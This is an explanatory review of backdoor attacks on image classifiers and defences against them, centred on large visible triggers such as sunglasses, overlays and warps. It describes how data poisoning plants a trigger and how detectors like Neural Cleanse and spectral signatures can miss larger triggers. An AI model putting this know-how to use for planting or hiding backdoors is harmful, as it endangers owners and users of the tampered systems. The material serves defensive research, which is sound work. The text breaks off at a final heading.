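# Defending image classifiers against backdoors with large visible triggers

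## What a backdoor is and what a large visible trigger changes

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a type of traffic sign, a person's name or a handwritten digit. It learns its rules from thousands of labelled examples, and nobody writes them down. A backdoor is an extra rule added by an attacker. When a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in a picture, the network returns the label the attacker chose, called the target class. On all other pictures the network behaves as its owner expects, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

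A backdoor differs from the better-known adversarial example, which fools an untampered network with a change computed for one particular picture. A backdoor requires tampering beforehand, but the same trigger then works on almost any picture.

Research on backdoors grew quickly from 2017, mostly using small triggers such as a bright pixel, a square in the corner or a sticker. Many of the defences that followed assumed that the trigger was small. A pair of sunglasses or a cartoon laid over the whole image breaks that assumption. How much this weakens a defence depends on what the defence looks for and on how "large" is defined.

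### How poisoned data plants the rule

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the procedure that many later papers follow. The attacker copies a random selection of the training images, stamps the trigger on each copy, changes its label to the target class, and adds the copies to the training set. Training then proceeds as usual.

Their first trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. In every case, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered images, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

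Ordinary training is enough to teach a network the backdoor. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a sum of errors over all the training images, including the poisoned ones. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) splits this sum into a clean loss over the unpoisoned images and an attack loss over the poisoned ones. A network with spare capacity can make both small. The attack loss may well be easier to reduce, since a stamped patch looks the same every time and handwriting varies.

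Gu and colleagues then backdoored a classifier of American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The network classified 90.3% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. A buyer who compared the accuracy for each class with that of a network without the backdoor would have had a hint that something was wrong.

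The attack described above is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the labels, so the training set contains a stop sign labeled as a speed limit. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned image keeps its correct label. The attacker usually alters only images that already belong to the target class, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong.

### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class.

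Measuring ASR only on images "from other classes" affects the result. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR over the whole test set, including the target class. With ten equal classes, a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class, so a clean network that ignores the trigger scores about 10%. Wenger and colleagues' results table for ten volunteers shows such a 10% in its "no trigger" column. Confidence thresholds also affect ASR. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) counts an attack as successful only when the network gives the target class a probability above 0.85.

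The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, but papers calculate it differently. If an attacker adds 1,000 poisoned images to 10,000 clean ones, Wenger and colleagues divide by the total and get 9.1%, while dividing by the original 10,000 gives 10%. The difference is small at low rates. The rate an attack needs varies enormously. Chen and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned pictures among some 600,000 to push ASR above 90%. Wenger and colleagues, who used photographs of real objects and a far smaller dataset, found that an attacker must poison 15–25% of the training data.

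### Mask and pattern

One formula covers patches, glasses and overlays alike. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, use it to describe a trigger in general form:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here x is the original image, x′ is the triggered image, and t is the pattern that holds the trigger's colours. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how strongly the trigger replaces the original pixel. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

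Take one pixel with brightness 200, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a trigger whose value at that spot is 50. Under a solid patch m is 1:

x′ = 0 × 200 + 1 × 50 = 50

Under a 20% overlay m is 0.2:

x′ = 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170

Outside the trigger m is 0 and the pixel stays at 200.

Somebody who knew the mask and the pattern could undo the overlay by computing (170 − 0.2 × 50) / 0.8, which gives back the original value of 200, apart from rounding. Under the solid patch, the same calculation divides by zero because the patch has completely replaced the original pixel. A defender who wants the true label has to work from whatever the patch left uncovered.

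### Three things that "large" can mean

Trigger area is the share of the image's pixels that the trigger changes. Opacity is the mask value m where the trigger lies. Each pixel changes by m × |t − x|, or opacity times contrast, and total pixel change is the sum of these changes over the whole image. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, also list a trigger's size and transparency as separate properties that an attacker can vary.

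Much backdoor research uses CIFAR-10, a set of photographs measuring 32 × 32 pixels. A 3×3 patch covers 0.9% of such a picture, a 7×7 patch 4.8% and a 16×16 patch 25%. The table compares these patches with other kinds of trigger. For comparison, its last column assumes that each trigger differs from the picture by 100 brightness levels at every pixel it covers.

| Trigger on a 32×32 image | Area | Opacity | Total pixel change |
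|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 corner patch | 0.9% | 1 | 900 |
| 7×7 corner patch | 4.8% | 1 | 4,900 |
| 16×16 corner patch | 25% | 1 | 25,600 |
| Sunglasses | the part of the face they cover | about 1 | 100 per covered pixel |
| Full-image overlay | 100% | 0.2 | 20,480 |
| Slight warp | nearly the whole image | does not apply | small, mostly along edges |

The overlay has four times the area of the largest patch but a fifth of its opacity, so which is larger depends on the measure. Neural Cleanse adds up the mask values, which gives about 205 for the overlay and 256 for the patch, and it relies on a planted trigger having a low sum. The sum ignores contrast, so a white square on a white wall adds to it without changing the image. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they chose was always dark in the clean digits, so their bright pixel always stood out.

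Sunglasses are the awkward case, because their area depends on how tightly the camera frames the face. Chen and colleagues pasted on two kinds in several sizes, thin black reading frames and purple sunglasses, with a mask that is solid on the glasses and zero elsewhere. (The network picked up the sunglasses more readily, which they put down to the larger area.)

None of these quantities is the same as visibility. At an opacity of 0.2, Chen and colleagues found a Hello Kitty overlay easy to see, while random noise was hard to notice. The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is a slight elastic warp of the whole image. It moves existing pixels and adds no pattern, so the mask-and-pattern formula does not describe it. Nguyen and Tran asked 40 people to tell altered traffic signs from genuine ones, after explaining how each attack worked. People got 28% of the answers wrong for the warp,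 where guessing would give 50%, and at most 7.7% wrong for the four other kinds of trigger, which included patches and overlays. The warp would rank among the largest triggers in the table by area, so area alone is a poor guide to visibility.

### Why an attacker might let the trigger show

A visible trigger can go unnoticed because, as Gao and colleagues point out, most deployed systems run unattended. Nobody watches each frame that a self-driving car processes, so a sticker that a person would find odd can pass unless the system raises an alert. They also doubt that making the trigger invisible helps the attacker much in dirty-label poisoning, since anyone who inspects a poisoned image can see that its label is wrong.

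To add a faint digital pattern, the attacker needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. A faint pattern placed in the scene itself is likely to get lost as angle, distance and lighting change, though not always. Nguyen and Tran showed their warped images on a screen, photographed the screen with a phone, and still measured an ASR of 96% on 50 images. However, photographing a screen is an easier test than photographing a street, and a person cannot wear a warp.

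An ordinary object can serve as a trigger. Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects (dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings). With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the seven reached an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 98% on VGG16, a standard network design. The earrings reached only 69%, which they attribute to position, because face-recognition networks respond weakly to the edge of the face. Results varied more on other designs, and white tape fell to 81% on one of them. The test was small, and few attackers control a quarter of somebody's training data, but the attacker only had to wear the object to activate the backdoor.

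*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for identifying the object that triggers a compromised network, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The correct object was among the method's top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute-force search.

A trigger that is easy to see during an attack may be much harder to spot for someone inspecting the training data. Chen and colleagues showed that a network can learn a glasses trigger from faint copies and then respond to solid ones.

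### Where a defender can act

The defender can first act before training, by trying to find and remove the poisoned images. This requires access to the images and their labels. The defender can also act during training, which requires control of the training procedure. In this case, the defender accepts that some poisoned images may remain and trains the network in a way that keeps it from learning from them.

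Once the model has been trained, a defender can inspect it and repair it. This usually requires the model's weights, some computing power and a modest set of correctly labelled clean images, as Wang and colleagues assume. It does not require the original training data. The defender's last chance is to screen or clean each incoming image before the model classifies it. Some methods at this stage need only the model's outputs. However, screening or cleaning slows every prediction, and false alarms affect innocent users.

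Where the model came from determines how many of these chances a defender has. A company that trains its own network on pictures collected from the web has all four. A company that downloads a finished model has lost the first two, and a customer who can only send queries to someone else's service has little beyond the last. Gao and colleagues note that inspection before deployment also cannot detect changes an attacker later makes to the weights in memory.

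A larger trigger affects the four points differently. A defender with the poisoned training data has images that contain the trigger, though perhaps in a fainter form than the attacker will use later. A defender with only the finished model and some clean pictures has no example of the trigger, and must either work out what it might look like or defend the model without knowing. When a triggered picture arrives at run time, the trigger is present again, and a large one is easier to see but hides more of the picture.

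### Pixels and features

Several defences use the network's internal activations rather than the image's pixels. Each layer of a network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by learned weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations.

For example, the digit classifier of Gu and colleagues takes in an image as 784 pixel values. Two convolutional layers slide small filters across the image to map where certain shapes occur. The next layer condenses those maps into 512 activations, and the last layer turns these into ten scores, one per digit. In networks for photographs, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes.

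Before its last layer, the classifier turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, which is a point in a 512-dimensional space called the feature space. Two sevens in different handwriting may share few pixels but still be close together in this space, because the last layer has to give both the same label.

A backdoor leaves traces in the activations of a network's later layers. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how strongly they reacted to the trigger, and the attack still worked after they switched off all but the top 1%. In their traffic-sign model, the average activation of that top 1% was 43 on clean images and 304 on triggered ones.

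Feature space is attractive to a defender who faces large triggers because a patch over a quarter of the pixels need not take up a quarter of the features. The measurements above come from fairly small patches, though, and may not hold for sunglasses. Wenger and colleagues tested four well-known defences against their physical triggers, including two that sort training images by their activations, and all four fell short. Their explanation is that these defences rely on poisoned and clean images producing different behaviour inside the network, and everyday objects on real faces did not produce that difference.

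## Cleaning the training data and training on data that may be poisoned

A defender who still has the training set can clean it or change how the network learns from it, but usually doesn't know how many images are poisoned, which label they carry or what the trigger looks like.

### Activation clustering

Searching the pixels directly for poisoned images works badly. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tried it on handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned. When they split each class into two groups by pixel values, they put only 58.6% of the images in the right group, compared with 99.97% when they used the network's internal activations.

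They argue that a backdoored network gives a genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with the trigger the same label for different reasons. The genuine sign activates the features of speed-limit signs, while the triggered one activates the features of stop signs and of the trigger.

The defender trains a network on the suspect data as usual, then runs every training image through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender then takes one class at a time and compresses each image's activations to ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative in very high dimensions. The standard k-means algorithm splits the class into two clusters, so that each point lies close to the average of its cluster.

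k-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The test that worked best was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and let it classify the excluded images. If more of them go to some other class than to their own label, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned. For one poisoned digit class, the new network assigned 90% of the excluded images to the digit they really showed and 1% to the label they carried.

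Comparing cluster sizes takes less compute. When 15% of a class is poisoned, the class usually splits 85 to 15. Clean classes split more evenly, though some reach 70 to 30. This check assumes that the attacker has poisoned well under half of the class.

The image triggers in these experiments were a few inverted pixels and a Post-it. A larger patch would hide more of the original object, so the new network might not recognise it, but the test still works as long as the network doesn't assign the attacker's label. In the Post-it experiment, the new network classified just 45% of the excluded images as stop signs but none as speed limits, so the test still flagged the cluster. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also suggest averaging the images in a cluster, which should make a large patch in a fixed position easy to spot.

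### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use similar activations but give every image a score. Write R(xᵢ) for the list of activations of image i. For each class, the defender does the following:

1. Compute the average R̂ of the lists and subtract it from each one. This centres the features.
2. Stack the centred lists as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the rows vary most.
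3. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared projection onto that direction.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned, and retrain from scratch.

Suppose a class has 900 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the averages of the two groups lie 10 units apart. The overall average then lies 1 unit from the clean average and 9 from the poisoned average. If v points from one group's average to the other's, a typical clean image scores about 1 and a typical poisoned image about 81, ignoring the spread within each group.

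The method fails if the clean images vary more in some other direction, because v then points that way. Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this cannot happen. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The scores separate the groups, with an error of less than ε on each side, if

(distance between the averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

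With σ = 1 and 10% of the class poisoned, the averages must be at least 7.7 units apart, so the example meets the condition. With 1% poisoned, they must be at least 24.5 units apart. The condition doesn't include trigger area, so a larger trigger makes detection easier only if it moves the poisoned images further from the clean ones in feature space.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used a single pixel, a small X or a small L. The method usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images, and it did worst where the network had learned the backdoor poorly. In one run with 250 poisoned images, the ASR was 74.2% before cleaning, and 57 poisoned images remained afterward. In another, the ASR was 99.8% before cleaning and none remained. Retraining still reduced the ASR in the first run to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks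 Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that another feature-clustering method also had trouble with subtle triggers and separated the groups poorly when the trigger was one pixel.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

Very small triggers can therefore be harder to find than somewhat larger ones, but detection doesn't keep getting easier as triggers grow. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) used activation clustering and spectral signatures to pick out the most suspicious 1% of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. Both methods were precise against a grid patch and a watermark but did poorly against four other attacks. Li and colleagues attributed the poor results to complex triggers that cover the whole image and blur the difference in activations.

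That explanation is plausible, but the attacks differed in more than trigger area. Two of the four kept the correct labels, and another varied its pattern from image to image. The poisoning rate may also have mattered. The attacks poisoned 10% of a training set with ten equal classes, so when the attacker relabels those images, they make up about half of the target class. At that share, the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned images, and the squared score doesn't separate them. However, both methods handled the grid patch at the same poisoning rate, so the rate can't fully explain the results.

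A trigger can also be large at test time and absent from the training images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against poisoned images that showed no visible trigger. The class held 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defender removed the 135 with the highest scores. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 was poisoned. Activation-based sorting also failed against the sunglasses and bandanas of Wenger and colleagues. Together, these results suggest that the size of the trigger matters less than how far the poisoned images are from the clean ones in feature space.

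### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues use a different signal, the speed at which the network learns each image. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks and tracked its loss, which measures how far its answer is from the given label. In every case, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six attacks, the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs (passes through the training data).

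Simply removing the images with the lowest loss doesn't work well, because many clean images are also easy to learn. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, only 26% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were poisoned. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore widens the gap. Write ℓ for the loss on one image and γ for a threshold. During the first 20 epochs, training minimises the average of

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

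When an image's loss is above γ, this is the ordinary loss. Below γ, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which corresponds to the network giving the label a probability of about 61%. The loss on clean images stays around γ, while the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that it ends up well below γ. The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10 with a grid patch as the trigger, all of these were poisoned.

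Setting aside 1% still leaves most of the poison in place when the attacker has poisoned 10%. When Li and colleagues deleted the isolated images and retrained from scratch, the ASR stayed at 100%. ABL instead trains normally for 60 more epochs and then spends 20 epochs minimising

(average loss on the remaining images) − (average loss on the isolated images)

The minus sign makes the network less likely to give the isolated images the attacker's label, which breaks the link between trigger and target class. The ASR for the grid patch fell from 100% to 3.0%, and clean accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network trained on clean data.

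ABL was less effective against a pattern blended over the whole image. It reduced the ASR from about 100% to 16.2% on CIFAR-10, 24.6% on traffic signs and 21.4% on a subset of ImageNet. Li and colleagues suspect that such a pattern is harder for the network to unlearn because it resembles textures in clean photographs.

### Are larger triggers learned faster?

Li and colleagues didn't vary the size of the trigger, so their results don't show whether ABL isolates images with large triggers more easily. It might, if a larger trigger gives the network a stronger signal, which would make the loss fall faster and the image easier to isolate. Their results do support the link between a stronger signal and a faster fall, since the loss fell faster for stronger attacks and for higher poisoning rates.

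The closest measurement comes from *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021). The paper multiplies the loss on the poisoned images by a weight β and raises β from 0, where the poison has no influence, to 1, where each poisoned image counts as much as a clean one. It plots the loss on triggered test images against β, and a steep fall means that the model learns the backdoor easily. On handwritten digits, the loss fell faster for a 6×6 patch (4.6% of the image) than for a 3×3 patch (1.1%). On CIFAR-10, it fell faster for a 16×16 patch (25%) than for an 8×8 patch (6.25%).

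This supports the first step only indirectly, because β measures how much weight the poison needs, not the number of epochs. Most of the models were simple binary classifiers, and on CIFAR-10 they used features from a pretrained network.

Larger triggers don't always make stronger attacks either. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of trigger characteristics, found that size affects ASR more than the poisoning rate does, but *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) reports a weaker effect from a 60×60 trigger than from a 50×50 one. It attributes this to the oversized patch interfering with the picture's content and no longer acting as a compact shortcut. That experiment tested models that group pictures without labels, so the result may not carry over to classifiers.

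ABL still left the whole-image blend with an ASR of 16–25%, even though the blend's loss was among those that reached almost zero within two epochs. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue reused ABL's isolation step in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* and found it close to perfect for most attacks on CIFAR-10, including the blend. The difficulty with the blend may therefore lie in unlearning the trigger after isolation. They name the WaNet warp as the exception, since it partly escaped isolation despite its large area.

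A direct test would keep the pattern, opacity and poisoning rate fixed, enlarge the patch, and count how many of the isolated images are poisoned. No such test appears to exist. Faster learning is a reasonable guess for solid patches covering up to about a quarter of the image, but the evidence is against relying on it for overlays and warps.

### Replacing the training images

A defender can also try to remove the trigger from every training image without first identifying the poisoned ones. *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data* (Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model takes each training image and generates a new one with similar content. A small patch in the corner contributes little to the content, so it usually does not appear in the new image.

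The new pictures still carry the old labels, including the attacker's wrong ones. To correct for this, Struppek and colleagues first train an ordinary "teacher" network on the original data, which may well learn the backdoor. They then train a "student" network on the new pictures, partly to match the labels and partly to match the teacher's predictions. If a new picture no longer contains the trigger, the teacher's backdoor stays inactive and the teacher predicts the true class.

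They tested the method on ImageNette, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes, resized the images to 224×224 pixels, and poisoned 10% of the training images. They describe checkerboard triggers from 3 to 27 pixels wide (0.02% to 1.45% of the image) and list results for five widths between 9 and 25 pixels.

| Checkerboard width | Trigger area | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, student network |
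|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.16% | 99.9% | 1.1% |
| 13 pixels | 0.34% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 17 pixels | 0.58% | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| 21 pixels | 0.88% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 25 pixels | 1.25% | 100% | 0.8% |

The defence didn't weaken over this range, and Struppek and colleagues conclude that it works even for larger triggers. However, 1.25% of the image is still small. On a CIFAR-10 picture, it would be a patch less than 4 pixels wide.

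The trigger's colour affected the student's ASR far more than its size did. The ASR was 1.4% for a yellow patch, 24.1% for red and 97.5% for blue. The diffusion model tends to copy such striking patches into the new pictures, and any trigger it copies carries over to the student.

The method also worked poorly against a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image at an opacity of 0.05. The student's ASR was 18.8% on ImageNette and 84.3% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, where ordinary training gave 80.0%. The new pictures often contained pink areas or flowers left over from the overlay. Without a teacher, the ASR on the 100 classes was only 1.9%, so the backdoor probably reached the student through the teacher, which still reacted to these remnants. Dropping the teacher isn't an attractive fix because it lowered clean accuracy from about 72% to 54%.

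Generating a picture took just under a second, so a training set of 50,000 images takes about 14 hours on one machine. Newer generators can copy a photograph more faithfully than the 2022 model in these experiments, which should improve accuracy on clean images but might also preserve more of the trigger.

### Planting a harmless backdoor

Liu and colleagues defend against a backdoor by planting a second one. Its trigger, which they call a stamp, cancels the first backdoor. In their experiments, the stamp was a black 2×2 square in the top left corner.

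The defender selects a small set of suspicious images, 5% of the training data in these experiments, using ABL's isolation step or another detector. A separate model then predicts the true label of each. If the prediction differs from the label in the dataset, the defender stamps the image and replaces its label with the prediction. The defender then trains the network normally, and it learns not to predict the target class when an image has both the trigger and the stamp. After training, the defender stamps every incoming image.

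The defender can also use the stamp to detect triggered images. The network should give the same answer with and without the stamp on a clean image but different answers on a triggered one, so the defender can reject any image whose answer changes.

Unlike deletion, the defence doesn't need to find all the poisoned images. Liu and colleagues report higher clean accuracy than ABL in every setting they tried and a lower ASR in most, though ABL had a very low ASR on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. They tested only the trigger sizes from the original attack papers. A large solid patch could make relabelling less accurate, because the separate model has to predict the true label from the uncovered part of the image. The attack might still fail, because random labels are enough to plant the second backdoor, according to Liu and colleagues, but the network would be less likely to classify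 triggered images correctly.

Later work has extended the idea. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes PDB, a related method in which the defender plants a backdoor during training to override any that the poisoned data might introduce. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the defender adds a simple parallel branch to the network during training. The branch readily absorbed the backdoor early in training, and the main network could then learn the clean task without extra data. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The defender plants a known backdoor in a finished model and then trains it away, expecting the unknown one to disappear with it because the two share internal mechanisms. None of this work establishes how well a defensive backdoor works as the visible trigger on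 an image grows.

### Certified guarantees

The evidence for the defences above is experimental, so a new attack could overturn the results. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues still list certifiable defences among the field's gaps. How well such a proof covers large triggers depends on whether it limits the number of poisoned images or how much the attacker changes them.

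Deep Partition Aggregation limits the number. The defender divides the training set into k separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on each image's content, and trains one network on each part. The networks then vote. An added image falls into exactly one part, so it can change at most one vote, and one changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the prediction stays the same for any number of added images r that satisfies

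2r < n₁ − n₂

Suppose a defender divides the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 250 parts, and the vote on some picture is 150 to 60, a lead of 90. Then no set of 44 added images can change the result. The proof doesn't depend on the trigger, so it holds whether the trigger is one pixel or a patch over half the picture.

But the limit of 44 images is only 0.09% of the data. Many of the experiments above poisoned 10%, and Li and colleagues note that some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. Each network also learns from only 200 images, which lowers its accuracy. The guarantee is only that the poisoned data doesn't change the vote on a triggered image, and that vote may be wrong anyway if a large patch hides the object.

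RAB limits the amount of change. It builds on randomised smoothing, which *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) describes as adding random noise to overwhelm the trigger and then taking a majority vote. In RAB, the defender adds noise to the training images, trains a network, and repeats this many times. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p the probability that a network trained this way votes for the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If p is above one half, the winner stays the same as long as

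√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here ‖δᵢ‖, the norm of the change to poisoned image i, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The proof holds the labels fixed, so it covers the effect of the trigger pattern but not any harm from the wrong labels.

In one example, the images are 32×32 greyscale with brightness from 0 to 1, and the trigger differs from the picture by 100 of the 255 brightness levels, or 0.39. With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, the limit is 1.28. The table shows the norm for one poisoned image and the share of votes the winner would need.

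| Trigger | Norm of the change | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 1.18 | 88% |
| Full-image overlay, opacity 0.2 | 2.51 | 99.4% |
| 7×7 patch | 2.75 | 99.7% |
| 16×16 patch | 6.27 | all but about one vote in several billion |

Only the 3×3 patch is within the limit of 1.28, and only if the attacker poisons a single image. Poisoning 100 images makes the norm ten times larger. More noise would raise the limit, but σ = 1 already equals the full range from black to white, and a network can learn little from images that noisy. A guarantee based on the norm is therefore close to useless against a large solid trigger, but one based on the number of poisoned images still holds.

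## Neural Cleanse and why trigger size matters to it

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is one way for a defender to inspect a finished model without the training data. For every class, the defender computes a pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class, then checks whether one class needs a suspiciously small pattern.

Researchers call this trigger inversion, and several later detectors reuse the same search. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. The assumption about trigger size in Neural Cleanse, which dates from 2019, therefore also matters for later detectors.

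### Searching for a trigger

In an ordinary network, it takes a substantial change to make pictures of every other class look like, say, a speed-limit sign. A backdoor creates a shortcut, because adding the trigger is enough. The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class, and so treats each class in turn as a suspect:

1. Pick a class y.
2. Apply a trial mask m and pattern t to a set of clean images x, which gives the altered images x′.
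3. Adjust m and t in small steps to minimise the loss given below.
4. Record the sum of the final mask values and move on to the next class.

The loss for class y is

[average of ℓ(f(x′), y) over the clean images] + λ · ‖m‖₁

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the altered image, ℓ is the usual classification loss, and ‖m‖₁ is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values. The first term falls as the trigger becomes more effective, and the second falls as the trigger becomes smaller.

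The weight λ sets the balance between the two. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the trigger keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to y. Every class has to meet this same threshold, which makes the norms comparable. A difference in size would mean little if one trigger worked on 60% of images and another on 99%.

The mask can take any value between 0 and 1 because the search relies on gradients, which require quantities that can change gradually.

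The running time grows with the number of classes. For a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours. For networks with 2,622 classes, a full search could take up to 17 days. They therefore stopped the search after about ten rounds and finished it only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones, which cut the time for the 1,283-class network from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

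### Comparing the classes

The search returns one norm per class, and the defender needs a rule for deciding when a norm is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse uses the anomaly index:

anomaly index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the norms' distances from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the norms are normally distributed. The defender flags a class if its norm lies below the median and its index exceeds 2.

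An invented example shows the arithmetic. A network has ten classes, and the nine clean ones have norms of 70, 74, 78, 80, 82, 85, 88, 92 and 95. The target class has a norm of 9, the size of a solid 3×3 patch. The median of all ten is 81. The distances from it, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 7, 11, 11, 14 and 72, so the MAD is 7. The index of the target class is

(81 − 9) / (1.4826 × 7) = 72 / 10.4 ≈ 6.9

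The defender flags the class easily. A score based on the ordinary mean and standard deviation would have been below 3, because the outlier itself inflates the standard deviation.

Now suppose that the target class has a norm of 64, the size of a solid 8×8 patch. The median is still 81 and the MAD is still 7:

(81 − 64) / 10.4 ≈ 1.6

The target class still has the smallest norm of the ten, but the defender misses it because its norm is above the cut-off, which is about 60 in this example. If the search returned every trigger exactly as planted, the defender would catch a 7×7 patch and miss an 8×8 one.

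The index also depends on the number of classes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that it is useless for a network with only two. The median of two norms lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the norms are.

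False alarms become likely when a network has many classes. Under a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the cut-off by chance. In the backdoored network with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues flagged the target class and 23 clean ones, or 1.8% of the clean classes.

The median is also a reliable reference only if most classes are clean. On a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes, detection became very difficult once the attacker had planted separate backdoors in more than eight classes.

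### The planted trigger is only an upper bound

The search looks for the smallest trigger that works, whereas the example assumed that it returns the planted one. The planted trigger sends other classes to the target, so if it meets the same 99% standard, the smallest working trigger can't be larger than the planted one. It can be much smaller, because training on images that all carry a 16×16 patch doesn't force a network to depend on all 256 pixels.

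A large trigger makes a miss more likely but not certain. In the invented example, the defender would miss a trigger with a norm of 256. But if a 5×5 piece of it were enough to activate the backdoor, the search could return a norm of 25. The index would then be 5.4, and the defender would catch the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues compared planted and recovered triggers in six backdoored networks:

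| Network | Planted norm | Share of image | Recovered norm | Recovered as share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 2.0% | 12.0 | 75% |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 1.6% | 14.7 | 92% |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 1.0% | 22.8 | 91% |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 1.1% | 171 | 30% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 6.9% | 311 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 7.2% | 574 | 16% |

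All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The two triggers that covered about 7% of the image shrank the most, perhaps because of the attack used rather than their size. In that attack, the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons strongly. Wang and colleagues think this leaves the network open to a wider range of triggers, of which the search finds the smallest.

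In those two networks, the recovered trigger lay in a different part of the image and looked nothing like the original. Wang and colleagues compared the 1% of neurons that mattered most to each trigger and found that the two sets shared only 10–12% of their combined neurons. The recovered trigger still identified the target class, so a defender can detect a backdoor without learning what its trigger looks like, though that makes the backdoor harder to repair.

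### Tests with larger squares

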